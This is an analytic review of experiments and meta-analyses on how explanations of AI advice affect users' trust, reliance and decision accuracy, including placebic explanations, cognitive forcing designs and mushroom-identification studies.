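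Yu's experiment on disclosure and accuracy lets us compare ratings with what people actually saw. 315 students answered 60 questions about their interests and got career advice from an AI. Half also read a paragraph on how the AI had chosen the jobs. For about half, the program secretly swapped their highest and lowest interest scores, so the advice was wrong. Afterwards the students rated how much the AI had disclosed, how accurate it was and how much they trusted it.

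Students' trust correlated at 0.42 with how much they thought the AI had disclosed, but at 0.00 with whether they had been shown an extra paragraph. A survey with the same questions would have shown a fairly strong link between transparency and trust, though the experiment showed none.

However, students who read the paragraph rated disclosure only slightly higher than those who didn't (4.77 against 4.50 on a seven-point scale), and the difference was not significant. The correlation between reading the paragraph and the rating was only 0.11. Even if the 0.42 entirely reflected perceived disclosure raising trust, the paragraph's correlation with trust would be 0.11 × 0.42 = 0.05, which is too small to detect in a study of this size. So the result does not prove that the 0.42 is an artefact.

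Other results from the same experiment make it more likely that much of the correlation between perceived disclosure and trust is an artifact of self-report. Students who never saw the disclosure paragraph still gave ratings above the midpoint when asked whether the AI had told them about its rules and logic. Ratings of disclosure also correlated at 0.17 with whether the advice was accurate, at least as strongly as with seeing the paragraph. People who got good advice seem to have remembered being told more. Holding perceived accuracy constant reduces the correlation between perceived disclosure and trust from 0.42 to about 0.16. This may overcorrect, because disclosing more could itself make an AI seem more accurate.

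Students' general tendency to trust was almost unrelated to how much disclosure they perceived (−0.02), so a trusting personality doesn't explain the overlap. The overlap more likely came from their impression of this particular adviser.

Yu's second experiment, with 168 participants, had a similar problem. Some participants read an explanation in plain language and others read one full of technical jargon. The jargon group rated the information as slightly clearer, at 6.08 against 6.01, so the ratings did not mainly reflect the wording. Perceived clarity correlated at 0.59 with how capable participants thought the AI was.

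How much shared-method bias affects the pooled averages depends on how many of the studies correlated two ratings. Yu's average is almost the same for the experiments alone, so the bias can't have added much to it unless some of those experiments also correlated two ratings. Atf and Lewis's average is more exposed to the bias because it may include many surveys.

### Trust questions that ask about understanding

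Random allocation doesn't help if the trust questionnaire asks about understanding, as Kizilcec's did. Other researchers count perceived transparency as one component of trust, alongside competence and benevolence. Explanations usually raise scores on items about understanding or transparency, because they are meant to help people understand.

The effect can be large. Suppose a trust scale has four items, one of which asks whether people understand the system, and answers to any two items correlate at 0.5. An explanation raises answers to the understanding item by 0.6 standard deviations and does not change the other three. The average of the four items then rises by 0.15, which is a standardized difference of 0.19 because averages vary less than single answers. A meta-analyst would record a correlation of 0.09 between explanation and trust, more than a third of Yu's average, although nobody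 trusted the system more than before.

Two common trust scales, both from 2000, overlap with transparency to different degrees. Madsen and Gregor's scale of trust between people and computers includes a whole group of items on how understandable the system is. Jian and colleagues' checklist overlaps less, though it does include an item on familiarity with the system.

Predictability is harder to classify. Aquilino and colleagues list it among the things people assess when they form cognitive trust, but Angelopoulos and colleagues count it as part of transparency. A researcher who gave people questionnaires on both could therefore ask nearly the same question to measure transparency, the presumed cause, and trust, the presumed effect.

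Questions about reliability create a subtler overlap. Suppose a patient learns that a diagnostic program was right in 95 of its last 100 cases, then agrees on a questionnaire that the program is reliable. She may just be repeating what she read. If she still wants a doctor to decide, her score has gone up without much change in her willingness to depend on the program.

Participants may not separate perceived ability from trust. In Yu's second experiment, the two correlated at 0.97 once the analysis allowed for noise in the answers, so both sets of questions measured practically the same thing. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.80, which is still high.

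None of the syntheses reports how many of its trust scales included items on understanding or predictability, so we can't correct the averages for the overlap. Reviewers could check its effect fairly easily by coding each scale's items and dropping the studies where those items overlap with the treatment.

### Explanations without information

An explanation might raise trust merely by being there. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), drawing on a well-known social psychology experiment in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which told them nothing new.

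Eiband and colleagues built a mock-up of an app that recommends meals to people who want to lose weight. It had no algorithm, so everyone got the same recommendations. They randomly assigned 30 people to three groups of ten. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third saw real explanations. They read that the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs, and saw its level of certainty.

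Each participant chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose a few kilos and whose least favourite food was salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Participants then answered questions about trust and understanding on five-point scales. The averages in the second row of the table are calculated from the published counts of answers.

| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
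|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (median) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average of the five items on trust | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Feeling of having understood how the app processed the data (median) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The empty explanations raised average trust by about three quarters as much as the real ones did. Eight of the ten people who saw the empty ones agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, although the app had told them nothing about it. All the participants had a background in IT, so a lack of computer knowledge doesn't explain this.

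The three-quarters figure is very uncertain with only ten people per group, and Eiband and colleagues sensibly reported medians without significance tests. The real explanations did score higher on the most direct question about trust, but we can't tell whether this was because they explained the calculation or because they displayed the app's certainty. The four people in that group who chose the salad gave this certainty as their reason.

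All four people who chose the salad after placebic explanations said that they gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than the mother's preferences. If that was true, the explanations changed their choices as well as their questionnaire answers. But the choice had no real consequences, since no actual mother had to eat the salad, and a gap as large as 0 against 4 would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

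Suppose that three quarters of Yu's average effect came from the mere presence of an explanation. The information in it would then account for a correlation of only about 0.06. This is not an estimate, because it extrapolates from 30 people and one mock-up, but no pooled figure rules it out. Yu lists only one of the transparency studies it summarizes, by Liu, as including a placebic version. Eiband and colleagues recommend placebic explanations as a baseline, since a comparison with no explanation can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given an explanation.

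The content of an explanation matters in some settings. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues had people use an image classifier with explanations that made more or less sense to a human. People who saw the explanations that made less sense significantly underestimated the system's accuracy. A bad explanation can therefore do harm where an empty one may help, possibly because an empty sentence contains nothing to object to, whereas someone who sees that a program identified a dog from the grass in the picture has a reason to doubt it.

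### Correcting for noisy answers

Yu corrected the trust measures for random noise only in studies that used a questionnaire with several items. If such a study didn't report its scale's reliability, Yu filled in the average from the other studies, which was 0.88 for beliefs and attitudes. Yu gave measures of behaviour and single-question ratings a reliability of 1.00, which assumes they contain no noise.

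An observed correlation of 0.25 therefore stays at 0.25 if the researchers counted how often people followed advice, but rises to 0.25 / √0.88 = 0.27 if they used a questionnaire.

The assumption of perfect reliability is implausible, because someone who makes one choice in an experiment might make a different one on another day, and one question about trust is normally a noisier measure than ten. If a single choice had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.25 would be 0.35 after correction. So the procedure may understate effects on behaviour by more than it raises effects measured by questionnaire.

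Correcting for reliability barely changes the average estimate for transparency, raising it from 0.25 to 0.26. The corrected average is also 0.26 without the 30 studies whose reliability had to be filled in. The correction matters more when comparing types of measure, because it slightly raises the questionnaire estimates relative to the others.

### From stated trust to behaviour

Yu also pooled studies that measured trust both as an attitude and as behaviour. The corrected correlation between the two was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.48). The 80% credibility interval runs from −0.09 to 0.61, so in some settings people's stated trust probably does not predict what they do.

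If transparency changed behaviour only by changing people's attitude, the correlation between transparency and behaviour would be 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.07. In an experiment, this is a standardized difference of about 0.14, compared with about 0.54 for stated trust. Across the confidence interval for the link between attitude and behaviour, the correlation ranges from 0.01 to 0.12. A similar calculation with Atf and Lewis's average and a single fact-checking experiment gave 0.08.

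The assumption could fail in several ways. An explanation might change behaviour directly. For example, a driver who sees that her navigation app has missed a closed bridge will ignore that instruction but trust the app as much as before. Explanations also take time to read, and people in a hurry may skip them and accept the advice. The correlation between attitude and behaviour may be stronger than 0.26, since Yu didn't correct for noise in the behavioural measures. If those measures had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation would be 0.37, and the implied correlation between transparency and behaviour would be about 0.10. But the causal effect of attitude on behaviour may be weaker than the correlation, because a good system gets both high ratings and frequent use. Finally, Yu's 0.26 for transparency covers all types of trust measure, not only attitudes.

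We can test the assumption on two other factors, because Yu published separate figures for attitudes and behaviour. The last column shows the attitude figure multiplied by 0.26.

| Factor | Correlation with trust as an attitude | Correlation with trust as behaviour | Expected for behaviour if attitude were the only route |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Whether an AI or a human did the task | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

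The method fails in both cases. It gives half the observed figure for performance and is far off for the identity of the task performer. Part of the mismatch could be due to differences in tasks or participants, because the attitudes and the behaviour mostly come from different studies. Even so, the 0.07 for transparency is best read as the prediction of one simple theory, which predicted the other two figures poorly.

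Individual experiments can show a wider gap than the pooled 0.26 suggests. Among the 315 students who received career advice, trust correlated at 0.73 with their stated willingness to follow it, but at only 0.13 with whether they picked a job the AI had recommended. In the second experiment, the correlations were 0.78 and −0.13, and the latter was not significant.

A yes-or-no choice can't correlate perfectly with a rating, but this explains little of the gap. In the first experiment, 71% of students picked a recommended job, which limits the correlation to roughly 0.75. A better explanation is that the choice was a weak test of trust. Students were only picking a job to read more about, and someone who had no confidence in the adviser could still be curious about a job it suggested.

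### Does the type of measure change the result?

Yu's results give no sign that questionnaires inflate the link between transparency and trust. If they did, studies that measured behaviour should find a weaker link, but regression analyses across the pooled studies found no significant difference between types of trust measure for any antecedent. Transparency is also absent from Yu's table of antecedents whose estimates differed meaningfully between types.

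That is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because the regression test also found no significant difference for the identity of the task performer. The estimates there were 0.07 for attitudes and 0.47 for behaviour, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. A test that misses a gap that large could easily miss a smaller one for transparency. The table is better evidence because its criteria were looser. An antecedent could qualify if the estimate for one type of measure fell outside the confidence interval for another. Transparency's absence from the table suggests that any gap was modest or that too few of the studies had measured behaviour for a comparison, but Yu doesn't say which.

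Questionnaires don't always give the larger figure. Performance was more strongly associated with attitudes than with behaviour (0.28 against 0.14), and removing the correction for noise would lower the first figure only to about 0.26. For the task performer, the association with behaviour was stronger. Older people reported slightly less trust in AI than younger people did, but behaved as if they trusted it more. Shrinking every questionnaire result by the same amount would therefore be wrong about half the time.

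Benk suggests that behavioural signs of trust, such as reliance, may give more robust results, and that researchers who use self-reports should ask about more specific beliefs. Measuring behaviour makes sense for someone deciding whether to buy a system, such as a hospital that wants fewer missed diagnoses and has little use for a trust questionnaire score.

But behaviour and self-reports can measure different things. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, then it is natural to measure it by asking people. A nurse may follow a program's advice because her ward is short-staffed, and a clerk may do so because a manager requires it. Both would look very trusting in the log files, but their answers to a good questionnaire would reveal their doubts.

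Questionnaires also have a technical advantage. Aquilino and colleagues included only multi-item scales because random errors partly cancel out across items and a single question can hardly cover a concept with several aspects. A single decision to accept or reject advice has the same weaknesses as a single question, and it also depends on whether the advice happened to be right.

Self-report is the proper measure for a theory about what people think of machines, provided the scale has no items about understanding and the researchers assign explanations at random. Ideally, they would also include placebic explanations. A study of whether explanations change people's decisions needs to record those decisions.

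## Experiments that separate better calibration from higher acceptance

Researchers who record decisions can still miss whether people follow the right advice. Suppose a company's AI helps users choose between two options in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. The company tests two explanations. One is a polished summary that sounds equally sure of every recommendation, and the other is a list of reasons that users can check.

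| | No explanation | Polished summary | Checkable reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice that users accept | 70% (56 of 80) | 85% (68 of 80) | 85% (68 of 80) |
| Wrong advice that users accept | 50% (10 of 20) | 70% (14 of 20) | 30% (6 of 20) |
| Total advice accepted | 66 | 82 | 74 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 74 | 82 |

Users accept more advice with either explanation and might well report more trust in both cases, but only the checkable reasons improve calibration.

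Accuracy can mislead as well. The polished summary raises the number of correct decisions from 66 to 74 because the AI is right more often than its users, so accepting more of its advice helps even if they are no better at choosing what to accept. In a task with two options,

share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w),

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a is the share of right advice that users accept, and w is the share of wrong advice that they accept. If the AI were right in only 40 of the 100 cases and users behaved the same way, they would make 58 correct decisions without an explanation, 52 with the polished summary and 76 with the checkable reasons.

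Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates a greater readiness to accept advice from a better ability to judge it. The theory assumes that right recommendations seem more plausible to the user on average than wrong ones, and that the user accepts any recommendation whose plausibility exceeds a threshold. The user's sensitivity is d′ = z(a) − z(w), where a and w are the proportions of right and wrong recommendations accepted, and z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Here d′ is 0.52 without an explanation, 0.51 with the polished summary and 1.56 with the checkable reasons, so the summary lowered the threshold without improving sensitivity.

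Researchers can also choose the cases so that the AI is right half the time. If an explanation then raises acceptance of correct and incorrect advice equally, accuracy stays the same, so any gain in accuracy must come from users getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. On such a set, users would get 60% right without an explanation, 57.5% with the polished summary and 77.5% with the checkable reasons. But participants would be working with a less accurate AI than they would use in practice, and may come to distrust it.

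### A negative correlation between trust and performance

Yu's meta-analysis reports a corrected correlation of −0.38 (95% confidence interval −0.50 to −0.26) between trust in AI and task performance, so people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse. The estimate comes from two articles, *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) and *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* by Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023). Yu interprets it as a sign of possible overtrust but advises caution because the result may depend on the studies' context and design.

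Two articles are too few to establish that the link hardly varies, although the narrow 80% credibility interval, from −0.48 to −0.28, suggests it. In both articles, the researchers chose which wrong recommendations participants would see, and that choice can determine the sign of the correlation. In the invented task, people who accept more of everything do better if the AI is right in 80 cases and worse if it is right in 40. Yu also cites a study by Kong and colleagues in which trust in AI was associated with better task performance, more creative work and greater satisfaction among employees.

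The correlation also isn't direct evidence about explanations, because it compares people who trust an AI more with people who trust it less. A designer wants to know how adding explanations would affect the same people. Both articles tested explanations, and neither supports the conclusion that they make decisions worse.

### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour, choosing both ingredients from lists of about ten. Most participants had help from a simulated AI, which the researchers had programmed to identify the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

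In two "simple" designs, participants saw the advice and its explanation at once. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI recognized and four possible replacements, each with its estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour. One design also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

The other three designs used cognitive forcing functions, an idea borrowed from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors stop and think. Participants had to click a button to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the app supposedly processed the image. The explanations were the same as in the simple design without the confidence message. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely weigh each explanation, because doing so takes effort, and instead form a general view of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations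 can improve.

The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove. The second row is calculated from the first and third, given that the advice was right on three quarters of the questions. It is approximate because the published averages are statistically adjusted.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
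| Correct where the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI where it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

The simple designs helped people overall but made them much less accurate when the advice was wrong. On those questions, participants without AI were right about half the time, compared with 8% of the time for participants who saw the wrong advice with an explanation. This comparison is better evidence of harm than the 64%, because some people who agreed with the AI might have made the same mistake without it.

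The forcing designs improved calibration, widening the gap between agreement with right advice and agreement with wrong advice from about 8 percentage points to about 19. Overall accuracy barely changed, because participants also seem to have agreed slightly less often with right advice. A loss of 5 points on right advice and a gain of 19 on wrong advice cancel out when the AI is right about 79% of the time, and here it was right 75% of the time. If people had responded in the same way, the forcing designs would have clearly raised accuracy with a much less accurate AI and lowered it with a much more accurate one.

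Participants trusted the AI slightly less with the forcing designs, though the difference was not significant. A meta-analyst who coded only the trust ratings would therefore record a small negative effect for the designs that made people better at spotting errors. The ratings can't show whether either group trusted the AI too much, because no point on a five-point scale corresponds to the AI being right 75% of the time.

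All five designs with an AI included explanations, so the experiment doesn't show what explanations add to advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance or increased it, but they did not test this themselves. They did test a display of the AI's confidence, and participants who saw it did not differ significantly from those who saw only the explanation.

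People may have followed so much wrong advice partly because of what the explanations covered. The explanations gave carbohydrate and flavour figures for the replacements, but the AI's mistakes came from misreading the picture. If the AI had missed the potatoes on a plate, its figures for replacing the carrots would still have looked plausible. To catch the mistake, a participant had to notice that potatoes were missing from the list of recognized ingredients.

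The trust ratings in this study help explain Yu's negative correlation. Trust correlated negatively with performance on questions where the AI was wrong, and the paper reports no significant correlation on questions where it was right. Following the AI when it was wrong was always a mistake, so the negative correlation mainly shows that people who said they trusted the AI followed it more. If Yu took the figure from those questions, it is evidence that stated trust can predict overreliance, not that trust makes people worse at the task as a whole.

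Buçinca and colleagues also found that results differed by participants' "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it more, the forcing designs cut the share who followed wrong advice from 77% to 57%, and the average trust rating fell from 3.89 to 3.56. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and average trust stayed at 3.93.

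The people who like thinking followed wrong advice more often than the other group. But the other group frequently chose a different wrong ingredient (about 38% of the time, against 16%), so their more frequent rejections were not a sign of better judgement. In a task with ten options, researchers need to check what people choose when they reject the AI's advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn against testing explanations by asking people to predict what an AI will say. That task makes participants study the explanation, much as a forcing design does, whereas in real use they would concentrate on their own decision. Such tests are therefore likely to make explanations look more useful than they are.

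### Poisonous mushrooms

Unlike Buçinca and colleagues, Leichtmann and colleagues included people who received advice without explanations. They asked 410 online participants to judge mushrooms with the help of an app. The team's later paper, *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, describes the design in more detail. Participants imagined they were collecting mushrooms for a stew. The predictions came from a real image classifier, and the researchers picked pictures of species with known lookalikes, including some the classifier had got wrong. For each mushroom, participants judged whether it was edible and whether they would pick it, then rated how much they trusted the app.

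All participants saw a ranking of likely species with percentages and a score for how likely the mushroom was to be edible. Half also got an explanation of each prediction, with similar pictures known to the classifier and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Separately, half of the participants read a general introduction to how the AI worked.

The group with explanations made significantly more correct decisions and had better calibrated trust. Neither the general introduction nor people's prior knowledge of mushrooms or AI affected performance. Everyone saw the confidence percentages, so the explanations provided a benefit beyond that of the percentages alone.

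Asking about trust after every mushroom lets researchers compare the ratings for right and wrong predictions, which they can't do if they ask only once at the end. An overall rating of 4 out of 5 could come from someone who gave 5 to right predictions and 3 to wrong ones, or from someone who gave 4 to everything.

These results can be true even though, according to Yu's summary of the same study, people with more trust were more likely to misclassify mushrooms. Suppose that, without explanations, a sceptic rates her trust at 2 and judges 8 of 10 mushrooms correctly, while a more trusting person rates his at 4 and gets 6 right. With explanations, another sceptic gives a rating of 3 and gets 9 right, and another trusting person gives 5 and gets 7 right. The explanations have raised average trust and the average score by one point each, yet the correlation between trust and score across the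 four people is −0.6. In this example, some people are inclined to trust more than others, and the explanations improve everyone's judgement without changing that.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* reports that the team repeated the experiment at an art festival in Linz, Austria. Visitors walked through an artificial indoor forest with a tablet, scanned model mushrooms and decided which to collect. Data from 328 of them again showed significantly more correct decisions with explanations. But according to *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, some of the results on self-reported trust and ratings of the app did not recur. A researcher who measured only self-reported trust might have concluded that the first finding was a fluke, although the explanations helped people decide correctly both times.

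The game at the festival used the ten mushrooms on which answers had varied most in the earlier data. This was a sensible way to shorten the game, but it favoured mushrooms where explanations could make a difference, so the benefit may be smaller for those that nearly everyone recognizes.

*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* also treats more correct decisions as more adequate trust. That holds if the AI was right about roughly half of the mushrooms, because simply accepting more advice would then not improve decisions. If the AI was usually right, greater acceptance could explain part of the improvement. The first experiment's separate finding on calibrated trust makes this less likely, but counts of the right and wrong recommendations each group accepted would be more direct evidence.

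In a third experiment, with 501 participants, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*) compared three kinds of explanation: similar pictures, heatmaps, and a new technique that linked the highlighted areas to concepts. Similar pictures improved decisions the most. Heatmaps, a well-established method, seemed less useful to ordinary users than the researchers had expected.

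The effects also varied by mushroom. Before the experiment, the researchers sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, where everything seemed to make sense, and worrying ones, for example where the heatmap highlighted the background instead of the mushroom. Explanations seemed particularly effective when they gave people a reason to trust a right classification or to doubt a wrong one.

This limits what users can do. If 85% of right predictions and 30% of wrong ones come with a reassuring explanation, a user who accepts only those predictions will match the acceptance rates for checkable reasons in the invented task. But if the heatmap looks just as sensible when the classifier confuses a death cap with a parasol mushroom, studying it harder will not help her. A forcing design can get people to look at an explanation, but this helps them tell right advice from wrong only if the explanation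 differs between the two.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 11 studies and found that adding explanations to AI advice produced a gain in accuracy close to zero, at 0.07 standard deviations (−0.15 to 0.30). Haag's larger synthesis also found only a small gain. The largest gain among the 11 studies came from an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on type 1 diabetes, which Schemmer and colleagues also cite as evidence that explanations can make people follow wrong suggestions more readily. If the same explanation had both effects, it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

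### Operators who overrule a machine

*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, a brain-imaging study by Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), summarizes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Participants whose trust came mainly from the swarm's reliability relied on it more than those whose trust came mainly from its transparency. They also rejected fewer of its recommendations overall, which Eloy and colleagues see as a possible sign of complacency. Participants in the transparency condition correctly rejected more recommendations and performed better on the task.

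Transparency would have ranked below reliability in a study that counted only reliance, but it ranks above reliability on correct rejections. Correct rejections can also mislead when reported alone. In the invented task, a user who rejected everything would make all 20 possible correct rejections but also reject 80 pieces of correct advice. Performance also improved in the drone experiment, so the operators were probably not just rejecting more of everything.

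Eloy and colleagues also describe a driving study by Kunze and colleagues, in which an automated car displayed its level of certainty as a simulated heartbeat. Drivers who saw the display took over significantly faster before a collision than those in the control group. A trust questionnaire might not detect this useful change in behaviour. How often the heartbeat prompted drivers to take over when the car was driving well would still matter.

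In their own experiment, Eloy and colleagues had 38 students work in pairs with an artificial agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. They varied how reliable the agent was and how much it explained, and both affected trust. They measured behaviour by counting how many of the agent's recommendations participants accepted. This count can show whether people accept fewer recommendations from an agent that makes more mistakes, which is one form of calibration, but not whether they reject the particular recommendations that are wrong.

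Explaining more did not make the task more mentally demanding in this experiment. Eloy and colleagues suggest that this depends on how easy the information is to take in. They cite Miller's advice to keep explanations brief while a team is working and save detailed ones for the review afterwards. Operators would then learn from the review when the machine tends to fail and use that knowledge on the next mission. Experiments that measure an explanation's effect only on the decision it accompanies would miss this benefit.

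### When higher acceptance is a gain

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, treat disuse, the failure to rely on a system when it is right, as a problem equal to following wrong advice. They find that much work on explainable AI concentrates on preventing disuse and neglects overtrust. That emphasis is lopsided, but disuse can be harmful, even in experiments best known for showing overreliance.

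In the nutrition experiment, for example, a participant who always followed the AI would have identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. People who saw its advice with a simple explanation did so in 56%. About 16 of every 100 decisions by that group followed wrong advice, and about 21 rejected right advice. Some of the 21 may reflect carelessness instead of distrust, since the participants were paid online workers on a 15-minute task. Still, accepting all the right advice would have improved their accuracy more than rejecting all the wrong advice, especially since they could reject wrong advice and still choose the wrong ingredient.

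Buçinca and colleagues list other tasks in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, such as choosing medical treatments, detecting fake reviews and predicting loan defaults. If an AI is much better than its users and they reject a lot of its advice, even a polished summary improves their decisions. In the invented task, it added eight correct decisions per hundred.

The value of the improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Compared with no explanation, the polished summary prevents 12 wrongful rejections and causes 4 wrongful acceptances, so it does net harm if a wrongful acceptance is more than three times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. For a film recommendation, the two mistakes are about equally harmful. For a mushroom that an app calls edible, a wrongful rejection means leaving one ingredient out of a stew, while a wrongful acceptance could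 be fatal. The checkable reasons reduce both kinds of mistake, so they help regardless of which is more harmful.

Raising acceptance is also a weak argument for explanations. If users should just accept more of a system's advice, the company could tell them how often the system is right, or let it decide without them. People usually stay involved because someone has to answer for the outcome, as Haag points out, or because they may notice something the system has missed. An explanation that persuades them to accept everything stops them from acting on what they notice.

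Visser and colleagues point out that lowering trust across the board would reduce overtrust but also reduce reliance when the system is right. In their view, the ability to identify reasons not to rely on a particular output protects people against overtrust. They propose that researchers treat distrust as a separate dimension rather than the low end of trust, so that someone could be high on both, hopeful about what a system can do but alert to its failures. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program every day and checks every surprising result would fit that description, but an ordinary trust scale might not distinguish her from a colleague who feels lukewarm about the program and checks nothing.

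The proposal is attractive, but Visser and colleagues acknowledge that research on distrust is scarce and that much work on the two-dimensional view repeats common-sense assumptions instead of testing them. A second questionnaire would also have the usual weaknesses of self-report. An experimenter can test calibration more directly by including some wrong advice, explaining the advice to only some participants, and counting how much right and wrong advice each group accepts.
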